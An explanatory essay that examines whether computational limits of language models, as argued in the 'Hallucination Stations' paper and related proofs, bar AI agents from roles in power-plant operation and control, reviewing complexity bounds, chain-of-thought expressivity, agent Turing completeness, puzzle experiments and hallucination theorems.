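# Do the Limits of Language Models Bar AI Agents from Running Power Plants, and for How Long?

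## What is the dispute about AI agents in power plants?

In January 2026 the magazine *Wired* published an interview with the computer scientist Vishal Sikka about AI agents, programs that use a large language model (LLM) to carry out tasks with little or no human help. "There is no way they can be reliable," Sikka said, and he agreed when the interviewer asked whether people should forget about agents running nuclear power plants. Landymore reported the exchange in *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*, an article for the news site Futurism. The article also reported Sikka's concession that the limitation belongs to a "pure" language model and that "you can build components around LLMs that overcome those limitations," which makes his verdict harder to interpret.

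Sikka is a former chief technology officer of the German software company SAP and studied under John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research. His claim rests on *Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025), a short mathematical paper he wrote with his son Varin. They argue that beyond a certain complexity, language models can neither carry out tasks nor verify the results. They do not discuss power plants in the paper, though they list "managing industrial equipment" among the jobs that companies now give to agents. The claim about reactors came from the interview. A power company would use a model alongside other software, instruments and staff. Whether the claim holds therefore depends on what these can do, and on the agent's job in the plant.

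### Language models and agents

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, such as the "walk" or "ed" in "walked". For each token, the model takes in all the text so far, performs a fixed round of arithmetic and assigns a likelihood to every token in its vocabulary. Software then picks one, adds it to the text and starts the next round. Engineers usually build some randomness into the choice, so the same question can produce different answers.

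Each such round is a forward pass. The amount of computation in it depends on the model's design and the length of the input, not on the difficulty of the question. Sikka and Sikka measured this on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. They found that the model performs 109,243,372,873 arithmetic operations for any 17-token prompt, whether it is a request to explain renewable energy or a small algebra problem.

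A model can still do more arithmetic on a hard question by producing more tokens, since each token takes another forward pass. Many models do this by generating intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before the answer. Sikka and Sikka doubt that the extra arithmetic is enough, but they leave a rigorous analysis to later work.

A language model on its own only returns text. An agent is a language model in a loop with tools and memory, so that its output can set off actions. *NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026), a paper on nuclear control rooms, describes the cycle as observe, assess, act. Suppose an agent looks after a pump. The surrounding software gives the model the latest vibration readings, and the model outputs a request for the pump's repair history. The software fetches the history and adds it to the model's input. The model then outputs a call to a program that estimates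 bearing wear and, after receiving the result, a draft work order. The people who built the loop decide whether the draft goes to a maintenance planner or straight to a switch that stops the pump.

Official guidance often uses "agent" more broadly. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) with eight partner agencies from seven countries, applies "AI agent" to software that uses machine learning to make decisions and start actions, so an agent in that sense need not contain a language model.

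A hallucination is a false or unfounded output stated as if it were correct, such as the number of a valve that does not exist. Sikka and Sikka extend the term to correct answers that a model reached by accident, when it could not have carried out the task properly.

### Five roles in a plant

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) compares a nuclear plant's instruments, controls and staff, taken together, to a central nervous system. Sensors measure temperatures, pressures, flows and neutron intensity in the core. Control equipment keeps these values within limits, and safety systems act when something goes wrong. An agent could work in five places around this equipment, and "running the plant" means something different in each.

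The first is office and maintenance work, such as searching documents, drafting reports and planning repairs. In August 2026, Atomic Canyon launched a Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant for US plants. One of its two parts answers plain-language questions using regulatory guides and technical reports, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*. Constellation Energy, which has the country's largest nuclear fleet, already uses the assistant, according to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026). Mistakes in this work reach the equipment only through people, but they can still do harm. AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* opposes generative AI even in licensing paperwork, on the grounds that tiny errors can compromise safety thresholds.

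An agent that advises operators works closer to the machinery. It follows the state of the plant and suggests a diagnosis or the next step of a procedure, and a human acts. Xiao and colleagues tested such a system on a simulator of the HTR-PM, a Chinese gas-cooled demonstration reactor. When the system detects the start of a fault, one component looks up the emergency procedure and matches its steps to the screens and buttons of the control room. A second simulates how long an operator would need and where the operator might get confused. A third, built on a language model, estimates the probability of human error. A final gate combines these results and, if the risk exceeds a set level, blocks automatic action and requires human approval. Xiao and colleagues favour a co-pilot because, they argue, giving an agent unconstrained authority would violate defence in depth, the principle that safety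 should never depend on a single layer of protection.

The next two roles are supervisory control and direct control. Much of a plant already runs automatically, and the IAEA gives the example of a water tank. A sensor measures the water level, a controller compares it with the set point (the level that the designers or operators want), and a valve on the inlet pipe opens or closes according to the difference. In supervisory control, an agent would choose the set points, such as a lower power output for the next three hours, and leave conventional controllers to reach them. In direct control, it would replace the controller and send commands to valves, pumps and control rods itself. Speed matters far more in direct control, and CISA warns that AI systems may not meet the strict timing requirements of industrial equipment. A language model can also influence direct control by writing the controller's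 code. The survey *When control meets large language models* (2026) lists projects that take this approach, which lets engineers test the code before it runs.

The last role is in the protection system, the separate equipment that shuts the reactor down or cools it when a measurement crosses a limit, whatever the normal controls are doing. *Instrumentation & Control*, from the reactor maker Framatome, states that the rods that stop the chain reaction enter the vessel within two seconds. Another IAEA document shows a typical layout in which digital equipment handles control and a separate analog system handles protection. An agent in this role would judge when to stop the reactor and start emergency cooling.

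These roles correspond only loosely to importance for safety. The IAEA sorts plant functions into three classes. Reactor shutdown and emergency core cooling are safety functions. Reactor power control is in the middle class, "safety-related" (a term that in the United States covers the top class). Control of the feedwater reheaters is also a control task, but it has no safety class. The display of information for planning an emergency response is safety-related, so some advice is in the same class as control of the reactor's power. CISA and its partners find that companies currently tend to use language models in their business networks and other kinds of machine learning, such as predictive models, nearer the equipment.

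A gas-fired plant has the same five roles, but its protection system has a simpler task, because closing the fuel valve puts out the fire. A reactor core keeps producing heat from radioactive decay after the chain reaction stops, so something must keep cooling it. An agent that saves labour is also worth proportionally more to a nuclear operator, because the largest day-to-day cost of nuclear power is operation and maintenance, which drives the number of staff. In fossil-fuelled plants, the largest such cost is fuel.

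Staff in a grid control room balance supply and demand across many plants and lines. Most of this work is supervisory control. They tell generators how much to produce and switch lines in and out, while automatic relays disconnect faulty lines. A bad decision in the control room can black out a region without damaging any plant. Researchers have already proposed agents for this work, including Grid-Agent, which appears in the same survey.

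### The argument in five premises

Sikka's reported answers supply a starting point and a conclusion. With the steps between filled in, the argument runs as follows.

1. A language model can do only a bounded amount of computation on a given input.
2. There are therefore tasks that a model must get wrong, and whose results it cannot check.
3. Controlling a power plant includes such tasks, or else demands a reliability that such a model cannot reach.
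4. Tools, checkers and people do not repair this. (A checker is a component, simpler than the model and separate from it, that accepts or rejects each proposed action before it takes effect.)
5. Power companies and regulators should therefore keep agents out of plant control, and will do so until the architecture of the models changes.

Premises 1 and 2 come from Sikka and Sikka, who offer a proof based on computational complexity, the study of how many steps a task needs as its input grows. The clause about checking matters because, if true, it would rule out the obvious remedy of having one agent review another's work.

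Premise 3 joins two claims that need different evidence. The first is about how hard the tasks are. Holding the water in a tank at the right level takes a subtraction and a small valve movement, so theorems about hard problems don't apply to it. Scheduling crews, or searching every possible state of a piece of control software for a dangerous one, can require a number of steps that grows explosively with the size of the problem. Sikka and Sikka use both as examples. The second claim is about how often a model errs, on easy tasks as well as hard ones. Safety standards limit how often protection equipment may fail, and a model could exceed that limit even if every problem it faced were within its computing power.

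Sikka himself does not fully accept premise 4. His concession in the interview contradicts it for at least some components. The paper makes similar allowances, stating that several models working together "can obviously achieve higher abilities" and citing efforts to constrain models by more rigorous methods, including those of Sikka's own company, Vianai Systems. None of this shows that a particular checker is good enough for a reactor, but anyone who grants the concession needs a further reason to tell people to forget about agents in nuclear plants.

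Premise 5 contains a recommendation and a forecast. The recommendation depends on how much risk an agent would add in a given role and on what it would replace. The forecast is about what companies, regulators and governments will do, which may differ from the recommendation. They might admit an unreliable agent because it saves money, or refuse a reliable one for decades because nobody has worked out how to license it. The IAEA calls the nuclear industry inherently slow to apply new technology because of the need for safety assurance. The words "until the architecture changes" also add a claim about timing, which is true only if the architecture is what holds agents back.

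### The main positions

Governments and companies have announced plans that assume far more automation than Sikka's answer would allow. 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms* reports that at an IAEA symposium in Vienna in December 2025, Rian Bahran of the US Department of Energy showed a slide that put human intervention in the normal operation of future plants at less than five percent. Microsoft has a $60 million partnership with the department to automate reactor control at national laboratories (Larson, 2026, *Microsoft’s $60 Million Genesis Mission Commitment Puts Nuclear AI at the Center*). In July 2026 the Chinese Academy of Sciences presented ADANES, a plan for AI control of reactors from design through decommissioning.

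"AI" in such plans can mean many things besides language models. The software Bahran described in the talk consists of digital twins, which are simulations that track a real plant, interpret its operating data and recommend action. A limit on language models does not automatically apply to them.

According to Landymore, leaders of AI companies believe that guardrails outside the model can filter out hallucinations, and that companies will trust agents once the remaining errors are rare enough. Zaremba (2026), in *Can an AI Black Box Be Trusted to Run a Nuclear Reactor?*, sees a conflict between the opacity of language models and the transparency that nuclear safety requires. CISA and its partners advise that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in industrial plants, and that operators should limit AI's active control without a human in the loop.

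Heidy Khlaaf, head AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told 404 Media that moving away from human control is unheard of in other safety-critical systems. Sofia Guerra, a nuclear safety specialist who watched Bahran's presentation in Vienna, fears that small AI mistakes could cascade into a serious accident and that plant staff could lose the know-how to step in.

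## What does the computational argument prove?

No machine can finish a task in fewer steps than the task requires. Sikka and Sikka start from this truism, estimate how many steps a language model performs, and name tasks that need more. They argue that a model given such a task either fails or succeeds by accident. But their estimate is far too low for the model they measured, and several of their examples need fewer steps than they assume. They also say little about what happens when a model can keep writing or call other software.

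### The proof

Software first converts each of the N tokens in a prompt into a vector, which is a list of d numbers. The central operation in a transformer, self-attention, then compares every token with every other to determine how much each should influence the rest. That makes N² comparisons with about d multiplications each, so the number of operations grows in proportion to N²·d. The usual notation is O(N²·d), which means at most a constant times N²·d for large inputs. Self-attention also multiplies each token's vector by large grids of learned numbers, which takes another O(N·d²) operations. Sikka and Sikka leave this term out. They reason that N is generally much larger than d because some models now accept a million tokens, and they treat N²·d as the computation for the whole model.

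They then look for tasks that require more computation. Listing every string of k tokens from a set of n tokens means producing n^k strings, a number that grows exponentially with k. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices (square tables of numbers) by the schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications. Their example of checking is the travelling-salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. An agent that had to confirm a 20-city route by comparing it with every alternative would have to compare it with about 10¹⁷ routes.

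To generalize from their examples, they cite the time-hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965. Roughly, it means that a larger time limit always allows programs to solve more problems. For example, some yes-or-no problems have a program that solves them in n³ steps but none that solves them in n².

They conclude from this, in Theorem 1, that if a prompt of N tokens contains a task of complexity O(n³) or higher, with n smaller than N, then a language model, or an agent based on one, "will unavoidably hallucinate in its response." A corollary extends the result to an agent that checks another. The checking agent has the same limit, and they argue that checking a cubic task generally takes at least n³ steps too, so one agent cannot in general verify another's work.

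### The size of the bound

Theorem 1 concerns tasks with n smaller than N. For these tasks, N²·d is always larger than n²·d, so n³ can exceed N²·d only when n is larger than d. In Llama-3.2-3B, the small model that Sikka and Sikka measured, d is 3,072, and it is generally larger in larger models. A cubic task with ten or even a thousand items is therefore well within the paper's own bound. Theorem 1 doesn't require n to be larger than d and, as worded, covers n = 10.

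The estimate is far below the paper's own measurement. For a 17-token prompt, N²·d comes to 17 × 17 × 3,072, or about 890,000 operations. The model performed 109,243,372,873, more than 120,000 times as many. Most of the difference comes from the term that the paper drops. Engineers estimate that a forward pass takes two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, for each parameter (learned number). Llama-3.2-3B has about 3.21 billion parameters, and 2 × 3.21 billion × 17 is 109.1 billion, within about 0.1 percent of the measured figure.

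That figure is also roughly 4,780 cubed. The largest n that Theorem 1 allows in a 17-token prompt is 16, and 16 cubed is 4,096, so the model performs about 27 million times as many operations as the cubic task needs. Longer prompts narrow the gap only slowly, because attention takes more operations per token as the prompt grows. Counting attention in all 28 layers, a task of n³ steps needs more operations than a single pass only when n is somewhere above 200,000, which exceeds the roughly 128,000 tokens the model accepts.

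The operation count is only an upper limit, so it doesn't establish that a model can do all these tasks in one pass. A programmer with 109 billion operations could use all of them on the problem, but a model performs the same multiplications in the same order whatever the question, and most of them are irrelevant to it. A pass also allows only a fixed number of consecutive stages, because work within a layer runs in parallel and each layer builds on the results of the one before. A task made of many small steps, each of which depends on the last, may therefore not fit in one pass even if it requires very little arithmetic.

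*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys proofs that compare transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. Under realistic assumptions about numerical precision, a transformer that answers at once can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that a circuit can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and with a number of gates that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length.

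Some problems that look easy probably lie outside TC⁰. One is tracking a finite-state machine, a device that moves between a limited number of states according to its inputs, over a long series of inputs. An ordinary program does this in n steps, far below N²·d. For such problems, the limit on a single pass is stricter than the one in *Hallucination Stations*, although it rests on the widely held but unproved assumption that TC⁰ is smaller than certain larger classes. Experiments also suggest such a limit. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) describes a test in which transformers had to combine a series of rearrangements. Without intermediate text, their accuracy was mostly about 20 percent, no better than guessing a number from one to five at random.

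### Hard problems and problems that only look hard

By the paper's own accounting, its matrix example never exceeds the bound when the matrices are written out in the prompt. Two n-by-n matrices contain 2n² numbers, so the prompt's length, N, is at least 2n² tokens. N² is then at least 4n⁴, which is always more than n³. The multiplication can also be done in fewer than n³ steps. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81 steps, and later methods need fewer still.

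Listing strings takes a lot of computation because the answer is long. A model makes one forward pass for every token it writes, so its total computation grows with the list. Any computer would have to do work in proportion to the output. With two symbols and strings of length 20, the list has more than a million entries, and a model would reach its output limit long before the end. Sikka and Sikka also include a variant that requires only the number of such strings. For n symbols and strings of length k, that number is n^k (1,024 for two symbols and length 10), which can be calculated without listing the strings.

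The travelling-salesperson problem is a better example, since every known method of finding a guaranteed shortest route takes a number of steps that grows exponentially in the worst case. But the figure of 10¹⁷ comes from the least efficient method available, although the paper does specify that the checker may use no precomputed bounds or other shortcuts. The Held–Karp algorithm, published in 1962, stores the best partial routes and takes about n²·2ⁿ steps. For 20 cities, that is about 420 million steps, less than one percent of the operations that the small Llama model performs on its 17 tokens. That model almost certainly could not carry out the algorithm in one pass, but the operation count doesn't show this.

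The time-hierarchy theorem cannot supply what the examples lack, because its proof deliberately constructs a hard problem. The proof uses a program D that takes the text of any other program as input, runs that program on its own text for up to n² steps, and then gives the opposite answer. D needs somewhat more than n² steps. It disagrees with every n²-step program on at least one input, so no n²-step program can solve the problem that D solves.

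The theorem proves that hard problems exist, but not that a particular problem, such as choosing the power output for the next three hours, is one of them. Mathematicians have found it extremely difficult to prove minimum computing requirements for problems of practical interest. The theorem is also about the worst case, so a program that fails on some inputs may still succeed on every input it receives in a plant.

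Sikka and Sikka also give a simpler argument for their conclusion, which is to instruct a model to perform more floating-point operations than it can on a prompt of that length. This argument works, but it applies equally to a supercomputer with a deadline, so it doesn't show that language models in particular are unfit for a job. And because Sikka and Sikka count accidentally correct answers as hallucinations, an engineer couldn't use even a valid version of Theorem 1 to determine how often the output is wrong.

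### Can one agent check another?

The corollary relies on the claim that checking a task's result takes about as long as doing the task. This is false for matrix multiplication, the paper's own example of a cubic task. In 1977 the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a faster way to check whether a matrix C is the product of A and B. The checker picks a random list r of n zeros and ones, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares the outcome with C times r. Each of these three multiplications takes about n² steps.

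The two sides always agree if C is correct and differ with a probability of at least one half if C is wrong. Repeating the check twenty times with fresh random lists brings the chance of missing an error below one in a million. For matrices with a thousand rows, the twenty checks take about 60 million multiplications, while computing the product by the schoolbook method takes a billion.

Many practical problems have this asymmetry. Finding a crew schedule that satisfies hundreds of rules may take a long search, but checking a finished schedule takes one pass through the rules. The travelling-salesperson example lacks the asymmetry because a claim that one route is the shortest is a claim about every other route. Checking that the route is shorter than 900 kilometres would only require adding up 20 distances. Plant staff can often ask for a plan that is safe and good enough, which is much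 easier to check than a claim that no better plan exists.

A language model still cannot do some checks, such as an exhaustive search through the states of a large program, but checking a task is not always as hard as doing it. The corollary also does not cover checkers that are not language models, such as the few lines of code needed for Freivalds' test.

### What more tokens add

Theorem 1 uses the amount of computation in one forward pass as the limit on a whole response, although a model makes another pass for every token it writes and can read everything it has already written. Sikka and Sikka doubt that this helps because each pass still has the same limited complexity and the number of tokens available for reasoning is far smaller than many tasks would need.

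Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) answer the point about passes in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*. They show that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by generating one token for each of the machine's steps. A Turing machine has a finite set of internal states and a tape of unlimited length. At each step, it reads one symbol, writes one, and moves one place along the tape.

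The construction uses the accumulated text as the machine's memory. Each new token records the state the machine has entered, the symbol it has written and the direction it has moved. The transformer needs only simple operations in each pass to work out the next step. It adds up the earlier moves to find the machine's current position on the tape, then uses attention to find the last time the machine was there and read the symbol it wrote. A fixed rule then gives the next step from that symbol and the current state.

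The power of the model then depends on how the chain of thought grows with the length n of the input.

| Tokens of chain of thought | What a transformer can do, on standard assumptions |
|---|---|
| None | Problems in TC⁰ only |
| Proportional to log n | Slightly more, but it still cannot decide whether a path connects two points in a network of one-way links |
| Proportional to n | Follow any finite-state machine |
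| Proportional to n² | Decide whether such a path exists |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

A task takes polynomial time if the number of steps it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of n. All of the cubic tasks in *Hallucination Stations* meet this definition, including matrix multiplication and finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points. A transformer can in theory do these tasks with a long enough chain of thought, so Theorem 1 is false if it covers models that may write as much as they need. Tasks that need exponential time remain out of reach, as they do for conventional computers.

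The proof requires the transformer's numerical precision to grow in proportion to the logarithm of the text's length. It also assumes an idealised form of attention that averages evenly over the chosen tokens and ignores the rest, and it slightly modifies a standard component that rescales the vectors. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* proves a related theorem for constant precision. It shows that a transformer with T tokens of chain of thought can reproduce any circuit of T gates if the length of its vectors grows with log n.

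A more important reservation is that these theorems are about what a transformer can represent. They show that suitable parameters exist by choosing them by hand, but training, which adjusts parameters to fit examples, may never arrive at them. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that a proof that no transformer of a certain type can solve a problem applies to every trained model of that type, while a proof that some transformer can solve it guarantees nothing about the models that companies sell. Kolaitis and Sengupta call connecting the formal results to the behaviour of trained models a central challenge for the field.

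Sikka and his son are partly right in their other objection, which is about the number of tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal themselves think that a polynomial number of passes through a large model is probably intractable in practice. If a model wrote one token for each step of an n³-step algorithm, it would need a billion tokens to process 1,000 items. A program on a laptop can finish the same job in seconds, which is a good reason to let the model call the program.

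### Transformers, agents and Turing machines

A system is Turing complete if it can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single fixed transformer is not Turing complete when its inputs can be any length, even with a chain of thought. It also proves that an agent is Turing complete. Both results bear on Sikka's reported concession that components around a model can overcome its limits.

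The negative result is firmest for models with finite precision, which store every number to a fixed number of digits, as all real models do. Consider the sums 1+1, 1+1+1, 1+1+1+1 and so on. Each has a different answer, so the model must distinguish every length from every other. But with a fixed number of digits, the signals that mark a token's position eventually repeat, and the weight that attention gives to some tokens becomes so small that it rounds to zero. Past some length, the model can therefore no longer distinguish all the sums. The theorem covers every task in which repeating part of the input always changes the answer.

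With infinite precision, the result needs additional conditions. Qiao and colleagues show that changing one token before the end of an input has an effect on the model's output that shrinks towards zero as the input grows. If the correct answer can depend on one such token, the model's preference for the right next token over the wrong one must eventually fall below any fixed margin. They also prove a version that doesn't require a margin. If training can yield a continuous spread of parameter values and the model has only a limited number of ways to write out its working, the probability that training produces a model that is right on inputs of every length is zero. They leave open whether an infinite-precision transformer could be Turing complete without any such assumptions.

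These results seem to contradict other theorems in the survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta, under which transformers with unlimited chain of thought can simulate any Turing machine. The results differ mostly because the earlier proofs let numerical precision grow with the length of the text. Qiao and colleagues regard this as using a different transformer for each length.

Qiao and colleagues describe an agent with two transformers, a memory and four simple tools. One transformer reads the memory and decides what to do next, and the other carries out the step. The tools pass text between the parts, update the memory, detect when to stop and extract the answer. Each tool runs in time proportional to the length of its input, and none depends on the problem. Qiao and colleagues prove that for any Turing machine, one can construct an agent of this kind that reproduces it, repeating its cycle once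 for each step of the machine. The transformers need only finite precision because each call handles a small, local piece of the problem. A single transformer with suitable prompts can fill both roles.

The theorem assumes a memory that can grow without limit and transformer calls that never go wrong, and the builder must choose the transformers' parameters to suit the Turing machine. It still refutes any claim that the transformer architecture by itself bars agents from some class of computation. The negative theorems matter less for plants than they may appear to, because they concern inputs of unlimited length, while a plant has a finite number of instruments and a model has a finite context window. No physical computer is Turing complete in the strict sense either, since its memory is finite.

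Qiao and colleagues also ran an experiment that separates computing power from reliability. They gave three language models 1,300 arithmetic expressions with 1 to 30 operators. In one condition the model had to answer in a single response, and in the other it worked as an agent, choosing one operation at a time, computing it and writing the result back into memory. At 30 operators the agent was ahead by 23 percentage points with Llama3.1-8B, 18 with Qwen3-8B and 35 with GLM4.5-air. On short expressions the agent sometimes did no better, or did worse, because each additional call was another chance to make a mistake.

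GLM4.5-air answered 72.92 percent of the whole set correctly on its own and 83.38 percent as an agent. Its mathematical errors fell from 341 to 126, while failures such as truncated or badly formatted output rose from 11 to 90. An expression with 30 operators needs only 30 small calculations. The agent still failed on one expression in six because small models make mistakes on easy steps, which no theorem about computing power can explain.

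### The Apple puzzle experiment

Sikka and Sikka argue that reasoning models do not escape their bound, and cite as evidence *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), an Apple study that was debated at length in the summer of 2025. The researchers gave models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Another was a river crossing, in which pairs of people must cross in a small boat without breaking a rule about who may be left with whom. The researchers allowed up to 64,000 tokens, took 25 samples for each puzzle size and checked every move with a simulator.

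Accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size in every puzzle. On the Tower of Hanoi, this happened at around eight disks. Near that point, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt made almost no difference. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign that current approaches may be meeting fundamental barriers to reasoning that generalises.

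Critics replied within weeks. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) calculated that at ten tokens per move, a solution for more than 12 or 13 disks would not fit into 64,000 tokens. He also noticed that the river crossings with six or more pairs and a three-person boat have no solution, so the researchers had marked models as failing on impossible puzzles. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes the same flaw. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote one with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens. He acknowledged running too few trials for a firm statistical result.

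Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, tested how tools affect performance on the river-crossing puzzle. Without tools, o4-mini failed on five pairs with a three-person boat and in some runs concluded that solvable puzzles were "logically impossible". With a Python interpreter, both o4-mini and GPT-4o solved crossings with two to five pairs by having Python search through the possible moves. That search was infeasible for 20 pairs with a four-person boat, so the result depended on whether the model tested and corrected its plan. o4-mini started with a wrong plan, discovered the failure by simulating it, and switched to a method that solved the puzzle. GPT-4o ran a flawed plan and returned an invalid solution.

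In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible crossings and the towers with more than 12 disks. They kept their main finding, and the evidence on token limits favors them. With eight disks, which take 255 moves, the first mistake typically came around move 40, long before the model could have run out of tokens. Lawsen had conceded that the collapse came well before the limit, and suggested that models cut their answers short because they misjudge how much they can write, but that does not explain an illegal move at step 40. On tools, the Apple researchers answered that they wanted to study the models' reasoning, and that a program that prints the answer would reveal little about it. That is a fair aim, but someone deciding whether to install an agent in a plant would want to test it with its tools.

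The experiment gives little support to Theorem 1. Sikka and Sikka describe the Tower of Hanoi as inherently requiring exponential time, which is true as the number of disks grows. But each move follows from a simple rule, and the models lost track of the task after a few dozen moves, although they had ample computation for it.

Later in 2025, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error (*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*). They used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without special training in reasoning, and called it separately for each move. Each prompt contained only the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. For each move, the system collected answers until one was three votes ahead of any other. It discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these were more often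 wrong.

The arithmetic of voting explains the result. Suppose each answer is wrong with probability e, errors are independent, and the first answer to lead by k votes is chosen. For small e, the probability of choosing the wrong answer is about eᵏ. With one error in a thousand and k = 3, that is one in a billion per move, or about a 0.1 percent chance of any error in a million moves. Without voting, the same model would have almost no chance of making all million moves correctly.

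The weak point is the assumption that errors are independent, because a model has trouble with some steps every time it tries them. One move in the run took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues also supplied the strategy, and the puzzle has an exact state and one correct next move. Their result shows that a language model can complete a long sequence of simple, well-specified steps, but not that it could find the right steps in a situation that nobody has specified.

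### Which plant tasks are large enough?

Most of the decisions closest to the equipment, like holding the level in a tank, take very little computation. A protection system compares measurements with limits and counts how many of its redundant channels agree. These tasks are so far below all of the bounds that the theorems have no bearing on them.

Following an emergency procedure is more demanding because each step depends on the earlier ones. A model that had to name the correct next step immediately from a long log of past actions might exceed what it can compute in a single pass. It would avoid this problem if it wrote down the current state after each action, or if ordinary software kept the record. The number of tokens needed grows only in proportion to the length of the procedure.

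Diagnosis can involve a large search. Suppose a plant section has 200 components and an agent must consider every combination of three simultaneous faults. There are about 1.3 million combinations, far too many to write out in a chain of thought. A conventional program could quickly test them against a simple plant model, but the agent would have to give the program the right problem and interpret the result correctly.

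The limits do apply to planning large maintenance outages, choosing which lines to switch in a power grid, and verifying control software. Software with 60 independent on-off variables has more than 10¹⁸ possible states, too many for any computer to visit one by one. But this difficulty predates language models. Engineers deal with it by keeping safety software simple, using methods that treat many states at once, and accepting good schedules without proof that they are the best. An agent that uses the same methods faces the same limits as the people and programs that use them now.

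Time is a tighter constraint than complexity in direct control and protection. Suppose a model produces 100 tokens a second and has to act within two seconds, about as long as the control rods take to enter the core. It can write at most 200 tokens, so the theorems about long chains of thought are of little help. The model would hardly need a long chain anyway, since it only has to decide whether a measurement has passed a set limit. An ordinary comparison circuit gets that right almost every time, and a language model would have to be as reliable.

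## Must a language model sometimes be wrong, and does that matter for control?

Some researchers argue that a language model must make mistakes however much computing time it has. Their proofs don't depend on how hard a task is, so, unlike Sikka and Sikka's theorem, they might apply even to a job as simple as keeping the level in a tank steady.

### A truth chosen to defeat the model

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) treats a language model as any program that takes in text and always returns text. It represents the truth as a function that gives exactly one correct answer for each input. Under its definition, a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it answers at least one input incorrectly.

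Their proof uses a diagonal argument, the method behind the time-hierarchy theorem. We number the models in a list, with each stage of training as a separate entry, and number all possible inputs too. We then define the correct answers so that the answer to input 1 differs from model 1's, the answer to input 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. This makes every model on the list wrong at least once. To make each model wrong infinitely often, we choose an answer to input 100 that none of the first 100 models gives, and apply the same rule to all the other inputs. Model 7 is then wrong on input 7 and all later ones. The construction also works for a list that starts with only one model, so every computable model errs on some computable truth.

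This argument is a weak guide to plants because Xu and his co-authors fix the models first and then pick a truth that contradicts them. In a plant, physics and the design of the equipment fix the truth before anyone chooses a model. Suppose the rule for a tank is to open the inlet valve when the level is below two metres and close it otherwise. A one-line program follows this rule without error. The diagonal argument still produces a truth on which the program is wrong, such as the reverse rule, but no tank needs that rule. The proof also applies to every other computer program, including the software in existing digital control systems.

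Xu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that without external aids, such as guardrails, knowledge bases and human control, language models "cannot be used automatically in any safety-critical decision-making". They call this a direct corollary of their theorem, but it doesn't follow, because the same reasoning would rule out the use of any computer. They also acknowledge that their proof does not explain mistakes on problems within a model's computing power, and most control tasks are such problems.

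They exempt models with external aids because an aid supplies information about the truth beyond the training examples. Shi, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary*, extend the diagonal argument to models that choose their answers at random, and prove that it does not apply to a model with access to an "oracle". But the oracle in this proof is right by definition, and the model only copies its answers, whereas a real document search can return the wrong page. For a model without an oracle, the guaranteed error may also be tiny. With a million possible answers, the proof only ensures that the model gives a wrong one with a probability of at least one in a million.

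### Facts without a pattern

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain errors that models actually make. They start with pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text. This produces a base model, which companies then train further to be useful.

Imagine a pile of statements, half of them valid and half random errors. A base model can sort the pile if we accept every statement to which it assigns more than a certain probability. A model that sorts badly must be assigning too much probability to errors, so it will sometimes produce them when it writes. Kalai and his co-authors prove that

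error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error − (valid answers ÷ wrong answers) − δ.

A question about someone's birthday has two valid answers (the date and "I don't know") and 364 wrong ones, so the ratio is only about 0.005. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the actual frequencies. Pretraining tends to keep it small, because a model with a large δ could improve its training score just by rescaling its probabilities.

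The sorting error depends on the kind of fact. A model can recognise a misspelling it has never seen because spelling follows patterns, but it cannot work out a birthday it has not read because birthdays follow none. The share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text can be used to estimate how many are missing from it, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 percent of birthday facts appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20 percent of them wrong.

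Plants are full of facts like these, such as the tag number of a valve or the alarm limit for one bearing. An agent could not deduce them even if it reasoned better, so it has to look them up in the plant's documents. The relation between the temperature and pressure of steam, however, follows a pattern that the agent can learn.

The argument does not depend on the transformer design or on models writing one token at a time. A new architecture that learned to imitate text in the same way would make the same errors, which weakens the claim that power companies must wait for a new architecture.

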